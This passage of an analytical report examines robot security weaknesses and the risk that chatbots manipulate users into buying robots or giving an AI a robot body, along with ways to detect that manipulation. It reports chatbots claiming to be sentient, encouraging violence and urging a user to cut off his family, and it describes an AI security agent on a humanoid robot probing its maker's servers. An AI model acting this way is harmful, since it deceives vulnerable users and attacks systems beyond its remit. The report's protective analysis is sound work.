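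These protections work best while the robot is switched off. A running robot has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder with root access may be able to copy them then. Laflamme says his attack on the G1 would have let an intruder replace the robot's AI models, and someone who can replace a file can usually copy it too.

Protections can also fail earlier. Rogerson reports Shuttleworth's view that weaknesses in the Shark vacuum's start-up and debugging protections allowed an attacker to extract its certificate. Model weights stored on a robot with the same weaknesses would be no safer.

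Keeping the model on a server protects the weights from anyone who has only the robot and lets the company cut off a stolen robot's access. But the robot then needs a reliable connection, reacts more slowly and has to send its camera footage to the server. Google made its on-device model for robots that can't depend on a connection, so some robots will have to store their weights onboard.

The only protection Google's model card describes is limiting the model to trusted testers. This keeps the number of copies small, but each tester still has to secure the robots that contain one. The card doesn't mention encrypted storage or secure start-up, though a model card would be an unusual place to describe them.

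None of the reports of stolen robots mentions copied model weights. This is weak evidence that nobody has copied any, because a recovered robot would look the same whether or not its weights had been copied. Someone with enough access to copy the weights could also plant a hidden trigger in the model before returning or reselling the robot, which would be worse for the next owner than a copy.

### A security agent on a G1

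A stolen or hijacked robot is also a computer that can run an AI agent. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this by installing an Alias Robotics security agent on a Unitree G1's main computer. The agent was designed to look for network weaknesses, and they directed it at Unitree's cloud service.

The agent listed the robot's live connections, looked for weak points and planned possible attacks. It tried to log in to Unitree's servers anonymously, but the servers rejected the attempt. It then prepared to log in with credentials recovered from the robot, but the researchers stopped there for ethical reasons.

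The experiment shows that agent software can run on a G1 and use the robot's trusted position in its maker's network. The Shark certificate poses the same problem, because servers that recognise a robot may accept requests from any software running on it. According to the paper, the agent worked without triggering any defences.

The paper doesn't show a successful attack. The servers blocked the one login the agent is reported to have tried, and nobody knows whether the next would have worked or how much access it would have given. The abstract claims that the agent could prepare attacks "against any target", which goes well beyond a test against one company. Alias Robotics also develops the agent, and the paper concludes that robots need defences based on it, so an independent test would be useful.

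The experiment also doesn't show that a G1 can run a capable language model, because the paper doesn't identify the model behind the agent or where it ran. The G1's main computer has 8 gigabytes of memory, which it also needs for walking and speech. A model with 8 billion weights would take up half of that even when compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the 27-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation would not fit. Most likely, the software ran on the robot and the model ran on a server elsewhere.

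If so, cutting the robot's internet connection would have stopped the agent. A small model stored on the robot could keep running, but it would be much less capable. A good gaming PC is better than a G1 for running a chatbot and costs far less.

The agent did not move the robot either. A laptop on the same network could have done most of this work, except for using the robot's own credentials. Unlike a laptop, a humanoid can carry a computer into places where a stranger's laptop would attract attention, but this experiment did not test that.

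### Tracking, locking and resale

The Berkeley police found the Kiwibot because its operator could both locate it and move it. A consumer humanoid may be harder to find. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the G1 has a satellite positioning receiver, but they do not list location among the contents of the status messages it sent every five minutes. Unitree could probably estimate the robot's area from its internet address, but it would receive nothing if the thief never connected the robot to the internet.

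In remote locking, the maker sends a command that stops a robot from working. Like account binding, this makes the robot less attractive to steal.

A maker with this power can also use it against an owner. daily.dev's *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me* summarises an engineer's account of a vacuum that stopped working after the engineer blocked its telemetry. The engineer gained root access, found signs that the maker had disabled the vacuum remotely, and got it working again offline. The summary is short and gives only the engineer's side, so the maker may have a better explanation than it suggests. If the account is right, the remote lock inconvenienced a legitimate owner, and a thief with the same skills could have removed it.

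A maker could close that gap by programming the robot to stop working unless it regularly contacts the company's servers. That would make theft less rewarding, but it would also disable robots whose owners keep them offline for privacy, as Valetudo's users do. If the company closed, as Embodied did, every robot would stop working. An intruder in the servers might also be able to lock all the robots at once.

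Second-hand buyers bear much of the harm from these locks. Someone who buys a used phone that is still tied to the seller's account may be unable to use it, and recyclers have had to scrap working phones and laptops that were still locked. A buyer who paid several thousand dollars for a used humanoid would lose far more. Buyers should pay only after they have watched the seller remove the robot from the old account and have set it up under their own.

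The transfer also needs to end the seller's access. If the old account still works, the seller could watch the buyer's home through the robot's cameras or drive the robot around it. The buyer can also get a map of the seller's home from a robot that isn't properly erased.

A company that locks robots needs a way to unlock them for honest buyers and for owners who forget their passwords. A thief can use the same procedure by lying to the support staff. Phone thieves already message their victims, posing as the phone's maker, to ask for the password, and a language model could easily write such messages or carry on the conversation. An owner who has just lost an expensive robot will probably be eager to believe that the company has found it.

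## Security practice among robot makers

The flaws in the Shark, DJI and Unitree robots became public one at a time, often through a single researcher's work. On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of such findings. VicOne, the security company behind the flyer demonstration in Taiwan, helped build it.

### What the database counts

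According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a group assessed 1,134 publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, using data up to November 16. It found that an attacker could use 897 of them (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example over Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware.

That leaves 229 records, about a fifth of the total. On the usual severity scale for CVEs, a flaw that fits neither description is "local", meaning the attacker either already has access to the machine's software or has to get a legitimate user to do something, such as open a file. If the group used that scale, some of these 229 flaws probably depend on social engineering.

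Only 255 of the records concern robots, so the 79.1% mostly describes other products. An attacker could use 167 of the robot flaws (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could have serious physical effects, but this is its own assessment, not a count of actual attacks.

For about two thirds of these robot flaws, therefore, an attacker would gain little by persuading the owner. This doesn't mean persuasion is a minor risk, because this kind of database records only product defects. It would leave out a case where an owner connects a chatbot through the maker's normal programming access, since that involves no defect.

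The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot flaws (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Robot makers are probably slower to fix flaws, but some of the gap may come from record-keeping. A lot of AI software is open source, so anyone can see the corrected code. A robot maker may change its cloud service or release new firmware without naming the flaw, as Unitree's unclear list of fixed versions showed. Some of the other 128 flaws may therefore have been fixed too.

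### Why the counts do not rank makers

The number of entries for each maker mostly reflects whose robots researchers have examined, so the maker with the fewest is not necessarily the safest. Unitree sells a cheap humanoid that a university can buy and take apart, while a robot that only a few companies can rent may have no entries because no outsider has examined one.

One project can change the totals considerably. IOActive (2026), a security company, says it found nearly 50 flaws across several robot makers in 2017, equal to almost a fifth of all the robot records in the new database. Good security practice can also raise a maker's count, because a company that pays for reports and publishes the results will receive more of them than one that ignores reports. A single CVE number can cover several mistakes, as it does for Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on the G1.

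The number of CVEs recorded for a robot also depends on when it was tested. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the number of CVEs published each month doubled in 2026. A robot tested this autumn could easily have more CVEs than a less secure one tested in 2023. Half of the flaws that AI discovered let an attacker remotely run software on someone else's machine.

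IOActive writes that hacking a robot used to take specialised knowledge and that this barrier "no longer exists". It bases this partly on a March 2026 paper in which an AI agent received only a robot's name and access to the machine. The claim goes too far, since Laflamme needed about three months for the G1. The paper was also a joint project with Alias Robotics, which develops the agent. But AI has clearly made flaws easier to find, and the number of known flaws will probably keep rising even if robots get safer.

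Modern Robotics & A.I. describes the records in the new database only as publicly disclosed and gives no rules for including or excluding a flaw. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier open collection. Anyone comparing the two would need to know whether the new database includes the old entries.

VicOne has an interest in the results too. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community "vendor-neutral", but the researchers behind VicOne's own robot laboratory organise the community's hacking village, according to its entry on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions. VicOne can also assign CVE numbers to flaws in robots, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, and it sells protection against such flaws. This doesn't make the figures wrong,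 and outsiders can check an open database, but it is a reason to give more weight to the counts than to the group's judgement about physical harm.

### Six flaws in one robot dog

The American company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Researchers in Spain reported three flaws in it in 2025 and three more in 2026.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes three security flaws in the robot. The most serious was that the robot neither encrypted its commands nor checked who had sent them, so an attacker could pose as the operator's tablet and take full control. The robot also trusted devices plugged into its ports, and its app contained login details.

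INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on July 27, covers version 5.5.0 of the control app. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without a password, watch through its cameras and steer it. Another let a second person join the operator's session unnoticed. The third let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

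This last flaw closely resembles the most serious one from 2025, because in both the robot cannot distinguish genuine commands from forged ones. Either the 2025 flaw was still present nine months after INCIBE published it, or Ghost Robotics introduced a similar one in a later version.

INCIBE wrote in both notices that "No solution has been reported at this time," a sentence Modern Robotics & A.I. was still quoting on December 4, 2026. This means that INCIBE had not heard of a fix; Ghost Robotics has military customers and may well send them repairs privately. But the company appears to have made no public statement, so owners have no version number to look for.

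GCVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, has an entry on Ecovacs mowers and vacuums that is about as alarming, since an attacker within Bluetooth range could in some cases take complete control. But the entry also lists fixed versions. The Deebot X2S vacuum, for instance, was fixed in version 1.49.0, so an owner can quickly check whether theirs has the fix.

The Vision 60 records also contain errors that a database could easily copy. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12989*, the central catalogue's record for the missing password, labels INCIBE's notice a "patch", although INCIBE reports in the notice that there isn't one. A program that relied on such labels would count this flaw as fixed. In the 2025 notice, INCIBE rated the flaw in the robot's physical ports as exploitable from a nearby network, and the flaw involving Wi-Fi login details as requiring physical access. Those ratings look swapped. The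 mistake wouldn't change the totals, but it would mislead someone who looked up either flaw.

### How makers take reports

Unitree created a security email address only after two weeks of discussions with the UniPwn researchers in 2025, according to BeyondMachines. Other makers have written terms for reporting flaws. Boston Dynamics' *Vulnerability Reporting*, UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), ANYbotics' *Responsible Disclosure* and Yarbo's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) differ mostly in what they offer the researcher. Ecovacs (2024) has published a standard for handling reports, and DJI has guidelines for its bug bounty.

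| Maker | Robots | How to report a flaw | What a researcher can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | Humanoids, robot dogs | Security email address, created in 2025 | Paid Laflamme $6,700 in bug bounties |
| Boston Dynamics | Spot robot dog, Atlas humanoid | Email | No payment, and no publication before a complete fix |
| UBTECH | Humanoids | Email | No permanent bug bounty, and a goal of fixing flaws within 90 days |
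| AgiBot | Humanoids, robot dogs, cleaning robots | Email or an outside reporting platform | Can remain anonymous |
| ANYbotics | Industrial robot dogs | Encrypted email | An invitation to report flaws in its online services and its own robots |
| Ecovacs | Vacuums, mowers | The company's security centre | Assessment by engineers and news of progress |
| DJI | Vacuums, drones | Web portal | Payment according to the report's quality and the flaw's impact |
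| Yarbo | Garden robots | Directly to the company | A promise of legal protection for research within its rules |

A company's terms for vulnerability reports are little guide to how secure its robots are. DJI pays for reports, but the flaw in its Romo vacuum was among the worst of recent years. Boston Dynamics pays nothing, yet describes some of the strongest protections of any robot maker. Ecovacs released its current reporting standard in September 2024, a month before ABC reported that strangers had been shouting abuse through its vacuums. A reporting channel is useful, but it helps a company only after someone has found a flaw.

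Boston Dynamics' secrecy rule is the most debatable of these terms. Someone who reports a flaw agrees not to disclose the details to anyone else until the company can confirm that it has completely fixed it. This protects customers while engineers work on a repair, but the rule has no deadline, so a flaw the company never fixes could stay secret indefinitely. Makris and Finisterre would have broken such a rule by publishing UniPwn, and Unitree publicly promised fixes only after they published it. UBTECH's 90-day goal is better for customers if the company meets it.

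Small differences in how companies ask for security reports matter to people who aren't professionals. UBTECH warns that it may overlook reports sent outside its designated channels, whereas AgiBot accepts reports through less secure channels and welcomes them from customers and the public. ANYbotics asks for reports of flaws in robots that it "owned and operated" itself. It may only want to keep strangers from testing its customers' machines, but a customer who notices something odd could reasonably wonder whether the company wants to hear about it.

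### What signed software can and cannot stop

Boston Dynamics has explained in unusual detail how it protects Spot, a robot dog for workplaces. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) describes a chain of checks that begins when someone switches the robot on:

1. Each piece of start-up software must carry the company's cryptographic signature before the robot will run it.
2. A security chip releases the key to the robot's encrypted storage, but only if nobody has tampered with the start-up software.
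3. The robot loads its remaining programs from a read-only area and checks the signature whenever it reads from there.
4. If a check fails, the robot refuses to operate.

Spot checks updates in a similar way, verifying Boston Dynamics' signature on the whole release before installing it. Each Spot has its own storage key, so someone who extracted the key from one robot could not use it to read another's data. Boston Dynamics keeps no copy of these keys.

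Signature checks help against social engineering because they don't depend on the owner's judgement. A chatbot might convince a Spot owner that an altered update was genuine, but the robot would still reject it. In February 2026, outsiders found a way around Unitree's update encryption that left the owner to decide whether to accept an altered update.

The checks don't protect against a misled person who uses the robot as intended. Boston Dynamics lets customers write their own programs for Spot, and anyone whose account has the right permissions can command it. A customer's administrator can also install outside code on Site Hub, the server that manages the robots, and decides when to update. These choices are sensible for a business, and together they come close to the partly locked design that would suit hobbyists. But they also let a deceived administrator connect a language model or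 delay a security update.

The company says it designed Spot to resist attackers who come in over a network and most attackers with physical access to the robot, especially if that access is brief. It concedes that Spot can't prevent someone from stealing it, and that someone with a stolen robot and unlimited time might find new ways to reach its data. These admissions make the document more believable, but it is the maker's own description from March 2024, not an independent test.

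Sabouri contrasts Spot's separate keys with the flaws that affected whole fleets of Unitree robots. He also rated defences on a nine-point scale by how close they are to everyday use. Defences for a robot's communications scored 7 to 9, which means operators already use them in the field. Defences for the robot's perception and for its human operator scored only 3 to 5, so they are largely experimental. The operator attacks he covers mostly involve people in virtual-reality headsets, not people persuaded by a chatbot.

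### Screening buyers

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. Ghost Robotics did not join them. The six companies were responding to "makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots", according to their letter, quoted in RoboticsTomorrow's *Boston Dynamics and Others Pledge not to Weaponize Robots in Open Letter* (2022).

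The companies also said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that could prevent weaponization, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). This is probably the closest robot makers have come to a shared promise to screen buyers.

A review of that kind is realistic when a company sells an expensive machine to a factory after weeks of talks, but much less so for a cheap humanoid such as Unitree's R1. If every R1 buyer had to fill in a questionnaire, they would mostly give the same few answers about research and entertainment.

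Screening would also be poor at finding people whom a chatbot had misled. It works on buyers who have a bad purpose and either admit it or lie badly. Someone who thinks they are rescuing a conscious being doesn't regard the purpose as bad, and may have a believable story ready, as James did. The pledge also covers only weapons, and a robot can watch a household or knock somebody over without one.

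Makers might do better to sell the robot to almost anyone but ask for more information before enabling its riskiest functions, such as running indoors or disabling obstacle avoidance. Buyers would then have to explain a specific request instead of their general intentions, and most would never need to make one.

### What European law demands

The Cyber Resilience Act is the European Union's security law for products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks, including most consumer robots. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, and most of its other requirements follow on December 11, 2027.

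A maker that learns a malicious person is exploiting a flaw in its product must now send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

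These duties apply to robots that were on sale before the law took effect, including a G1 already in a European laboratory. In 2024, attackers hijacked robot vacuums and used them to shout abuse at the owners. The attacks would clearly have called for a report if they had happened in Europe and the duties had applied then.

Makers would probably not have to report most of the flaws in this field under this rule. Researchers found UniPwn, UniBLEed and the Shark certificate problem, and nobody is known to have used them against customers. INCIBE lists no exploitation of the Vision 60 flaws. A maker can therefore leave a published flaw unfixed today without having to report it under the rule. The law also exempts products developed exclusively for defence, though a robot dog that civilian security teams can buy might not qualify.

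The requirements that take effect in December 2027 should matter more. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, publish a contact address and a disclosure policy, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. A maker that closes down will have to warn its users beforehand. The warning would give families time to prepare, though it would not have kept Embodied's Moxie robots talking. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

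AgiBot released its disclosure policy a week before the reporting duties began. The timing may be a coincidence, since the law didn't yet require such a policy, but a company that has 24 hours to react to an attack needs to know who handles incoming security reports.

Robots sold before December 2027 are exempt from most of the later requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them. This is a serious gap, because makers have been shipping tens of thousands of humanoids a year and a robot can last longer than a phone. UK law partly fills the gap for consumers there. Since April 2024, it has required makers of connected consumer products to state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The period can be short, but buyers can at least compare it with the price.

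### What other countries demand

The most visible American measure restricts robots based on where they come from. Because of the Federal Communications Commission's national security listing, new Unitree equipment generally can't get the approval that devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth need before going on sale in the United States. Such a listing normally doesn't affect models that already have approval, and it doesn't require anyone to repair robots Americans already own.

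Damion Shelton, co-founder and chairman of Agility Robotics, cited the Alias Robotics papers on the G1 before a US Senate subcommittee, according to Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate*. He told the senators that a flaw in a Chinese humanoid allowed "remote takeover" and that the robot sent operational data to a distant server. Both points have a basis in the papers, but the takeover worked only within Bluetooth range. Agility competes with Chinese makers, so Shelton had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

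There is a reasonable case for treating foreign robots differently, because a government may be able to force a company to hand over its customers' data, and encryption against outsiders doesn't prevent that. But a robot's country of origin is a poor guide to how secure it is against everyone else. The Vision 60 and the Shark vacuums come from American companies, so a rule about foreign humanoids would not have covered them. Unitree also fixed its missing ownership check faster than Ghost Robotics appears to have fixed any of its own flaws.

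Other American rules are milder. California has required makers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features since 2020. VicOne also mentions the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary US label for connected products, and GB/T 45502-2025, a recommended but not compulsory security baseline for service robots in China. A label would help people choosing a home robot, since they have no practical way to inspect its firmware.

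### Customers whom an AI system has manipulated

Boston Dynamics' reporting rules mention social engineering only to forbid researchers from using it. Such bans are common and reasonable, since they protect a company's staff and customers from being deceived in the name of research. But they also lead outside researchers to look for flaws in the software and not in the support desk. Researchers are not allowed to test, for example, whether a thief could talk an employee into unlocking a stolen robot.

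Spot's security model has a similar gap. It covers attackers who break in over the network and attackers who open the robot's case, but not an authorised user whom a chatbot has deceived. Such a user needs to do neither, and Spot cannot distinguish them from any other customer.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty also seems not to cover cases where a chatbot persuades an owner to connect it to a robot. The Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used "without permission of the system owner", and a persuaded owner has given permission. A lawyer could argue that permission obtained by deception doesn't count, but the duty would still require a flaw, and an owner who connects a chatbot in the normal way hasn't used one. The Act's wider duties, which begin in 2027, are more likely to apply, because makers will have to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable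 use. After the Gavalas and James cases, a maker could hardly call it unforeseeable that a chatbot might persuade someone to give it a robot body.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the manipulation itself. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if distorting behaviour was not the system's objective. Its application to conversations in which a chatbot and its user gradually build up a delusion is less clear, because nobody designed the manipulation and a court would have to decide what "purposefully" means for a language model.

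That ban applies to whoever supplies or uses the AI system. If one company's chatbot persuades a person to buy another company's robot, the robot's maker has no duty under the ban. But with a companion robot such as UBTECH's U1 or the Eiliko toy, the same company may sell both the body and the character that talks to the owner, and it would then have a duty under the ban.

Without waiting for a law, robot makers could allow social engineering tests on volunteers, similar to Heiding and Lermen's tests with phishing emails. One test might measure how often support staff unlock a robot for a caller with a convincing story. Another could measure how many owners install an unofficial update because a chatbot recommends it, and whether a plain warning on the robot's screen or app dissuades them.

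## How an attempt could be detected, and by whom

Tests on volunteers could measure how often owners act on a chatbot's bad advice, but they would not catch a real case in progress. Evidence of a real case is split among several companies and the people close to the user.

| Step | Who holds evidence | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | AI company | Both sides of the conversation |
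| | Household | Secrecy, new beliefs, long hours with a chatbot |
| Acquisition | Seller | The order and any questions from the buyer |
| | Bank | The amount and the payee |
| | Carrier | The address, the delivery date and the signature |
| Connection | Maker | The activation and the owner's account |
| | AI company | Requests from the robot, if the model runs on its servers |
| Modification | Maker | The firmware version and support requests |
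| | AI company | Questions about changing the software |
| Use | Maker | Telemetry |
| | Household | What the robot does |

### What AI companies look for

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan users' messages and account activity. Trained reviewers then read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

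These rules cover violence, but a plan to give a chatbot a body may not involve any. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators originally looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. James's plan to rescue ChatGPT fits none of the problems they looked for, and it would not fit the newer rules on violence either.

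After monitoring detects a possible threat, someone has to decide how to respond. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

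OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning at the time, but that it would refer the same account to the police under its newer, more flexible criteria (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI discovered the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public. Van Dort proposes a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, so that companies would no longer decide what to report by their own rules.

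In a Florida case that ended better, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report. In May 2026, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers checked on the woman, who had saved screenshots of his threats to her, and arrested the man. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

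The sheriff's office got only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Those messages were enough to establish a threat, but in a case like Gavalas's, any manipulation would be in the chatbot's replies.

The replies can contain a lot of evidence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. In about one in three cases where a user admitted to thinking about violence, the chatbot's reply was encouraging.

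An AI company could therefore look for claims of sentience in its own model's output, which would be less intrusive than judging each user's state of mind. But Moore and colleagues built their tool to describe conversations, not to detect delusions. Everyone in their sample had shown signs of delusion, so the study does not show how often the tool would flag an ordinary conversation.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. They also found users who had acted on conspiracy theories that the model had endorsed. Privacy restrictions required them to analyse each conversation separately, so they could easily have underestimated beliefs that grew over weeks of separate chats.

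Complaints won't make up for this. Sharma and colleagues found that users who submitted feedback rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harms more favorably than average. Human reviewers are also scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

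### Orders, payments and parcels

Online sellers mostly check for stolen cards and false identities. A misled buyer who uses their own card and has the robot sent to their own home correctly passes those checks. No robot seller appears to have published a policy on customers manipulated by a chatbot.

Banks look for unusual payments and for payees linked to fraud. In the phishing study, a bank stopped the retired physician's scam payment. These checks would help against a fake robot shop, but they are less likely to stop a payment to a real one, because the payee is legitimate and people occasionally spend several thousand dollars on a machine.

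Since October 2024, banks in Britain have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. This power may not cover a payment prompted by a delusion that grew out of a conversation nobody planned, because there may be no dishonest person to suspect.

The carrier knows the least, since it checks shipments for customs and dangerous goods, such as a humanoid's lithium battery, and has no reason to ask why someone ordered the robot.

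### What the maker and the household can notice

A maker learns when an owner activates a robot, which account it belongs to and often which firmware it runs. Some makers also receive data constantly. Sabouri notes that Unitree's robots kept a permanent connection to the company's servers through a service called CloudSail, in addition to the G1's regular status messages.

Possible warning signs include firmware the maker never released, a disabled safety function, and an outside program that takes control soon after activation. Makers may already look for some of these to find faults or intruders, but none of the makers discussed here has described using them to identify owners who have been manipulated. Owners who have replaced the maker's cloud, as Valetudo's users do, send the maker no data to examine.

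Support requests might be more revealing, because someone who believes a conscious being is trapped inside a robot could ask the maker how to let it out. A company could train its support staff to recognise such questions and respond kindly, without collecting any new data.

Family and friends have no monitoring system, but they can see both the person and the robot. Gavalas's father and James's friends noticed something but lacked the context to interpret it. A chatbot can also weaken this safeguard by urging the person to withdraw from them. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas to cut off contact with his father, according to Chow.

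### Why no one sees the whole chain

The AI company may know why a person wants a robot without learning whether they bought one. The seller and the bank know about the purchase but not the reason for it, and the maker has contact with the owner only after delivery. Shopping agents bring some of this information together. When someone buys through ChatGPT Wallet, for example, OpenAI handles both the conversation and the payment.

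Investigators of organised crime have the same problem. OpenAI writes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that an operation may use different AI models at different points. OpenAI (2025) had already written that "no one entity has a monopoly on detection".

Online companies share information about criminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and other scams and may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, banned the accounts, and passed further signals to industry partners and authorities. The report does not name those partners or mention any hardware maker. AI companies and robot makers appear to have no published arrangement for warning each other about manipulated customers.

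Child protection is the most developed model for sharing information. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 126,597 submissions to the American clearing house for child exploitation reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* stresses coordination between organisations and announces a new detection tool. But this model would be hard to copy for persuasion, which is different in every conversation and mostly legal. For child abuse material, the law defines what is illegal, American companies must report what they find, and software can recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint.

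Sharing information could still help against fraudsters, because they reuse their tools. If a criminal set up a fake robot shop or sent owners an altered firmware file, an AI company could describe the shop or the file to the robot's maker without naming any victim.

In a case like James's, there would be no criminal to report. The AI company could share only his name and its guess about his mental health, both highly sensitive. The robot maker could do little with them except refuse him a robot or watch him more closely. Sharing them seems hard to justify unless someone is in serious danger, and then the police or a doctor would be a better recipient.

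### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people activate 100,000 robots in a year and that 20 of those activations follow manipulation by a language model. A check that catches 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 18 manipulated activations and about 1,000 others. When manipulation is this rare, even a low error rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections.

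The check finds 18 of the 20 cases. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,980 owners, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Reviewing each alarm for half an hour would take an employee more than 500 hours, nearly all of it spent on owners whom no one had manipulated.

If the maker then applies a second check of the same quality to everyone flagged, and the two checks make their mistakes independently, about 16 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. That would be a great improvement, but the two checks together would miss about four of the 20 real cases.

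The two checks are probably not independent, though, because a hobbyist who connects a language model and alters the software in the first week may look suspicious to any check that relies on the maker's data. If the added check repeated 30% of the original check's 1,000 false alarms, 300 would remain.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 18 | about 1,000 | under 2% |
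| Two independent checks | about 16 | about 10 | about 62% |
| Two checks that overlap | about 16 | about 300 | about 5% |

Checks are more likely to be independent if they draw on different kinds of evidence. In the Florida case, the police had the man's messages to ChatGPT and screenshots his former girlfriend had saved. For a robot, the equivalent might be telemetry and a conversation with the owner.

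Published figures don't show how accurate existing systems are. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. It would also help to know how many referrals were justified. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

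The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what follows an alarm. Asking 1,000 owners an unnecessary question on a screen is a small nuisance, but sending the police to 1,000 homes would be a disaster. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI argued that too much reporting could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). That argument did not persuade the Canadian government after eight deaths, but it is reasonable for the much larger number of users who will never hurt anyone.

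### Watching the robot means watching the home

A robot's maker can detect more if it collects more data from the robot, but the household then has less privacy. A brief status report can show that obstacle avoidance is off. The maker would probably need a record of the commands to find out whether a chatbot is directing the robot, and it might need pictures or sound from inside the house to judge whether the robot is doing any harm.

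The records can also be misused. Anyone with access to Energize Lab's stored conversations, including an outsider, could have used them to spot a troubled owner. Governments can request stored data too. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests.

A robot could instead keep a detailed log in its own memory and send the maker only a short notice when someone disables a safety function. The owner could open the log, and so could a court after an accident. This seems a good compromise for a household robot. But it would do little to prevent a first incident, because the owner who controls the log may be the person the chatbot has misled.

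False alarms would mostly harm hobbyists and researchers. They buy robots to alter them, so they would face repeated questions and perhaps lose access to a machine they need for work. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban. A maker that could lock a robot worth thousands of dollars would need to offer at least an appeal, and answer it quickly.

### Slowing down the purchase

A waiting period before an expensive order becomes final would give the buyer time to reconsider and other people time to notice. The fundraising experiment offers some indirect evidence for this, since the model's effect on donations had faded months later. European consumers already have a similar chance to reconsider because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery.

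A warning at the checkout looks less promising, since clear labels barely reduced the chatbot's influence in the book experiment. A delay does not rely on the buyer believing a warning. Long delivery times have caused such a delay by accident, but this protection is disappearing now that Unitree sells the R1 for immediate delivery.

The main objection to a waiting period is that the buyer keeps talking to the chatbot during it, and a chatbot that has explained away a missing truck can explain away a delay. A waiting period would also delay every other customer. No one appears to have tested one on people in the middle of a delusion, or on robot buyers of any kind.

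### Asking a second person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative to be contacted about possible self-harm. The nominee must accept. If automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact. Trained reviewers then assess the case, and usually aim to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason but doesn't include a chat transcript.

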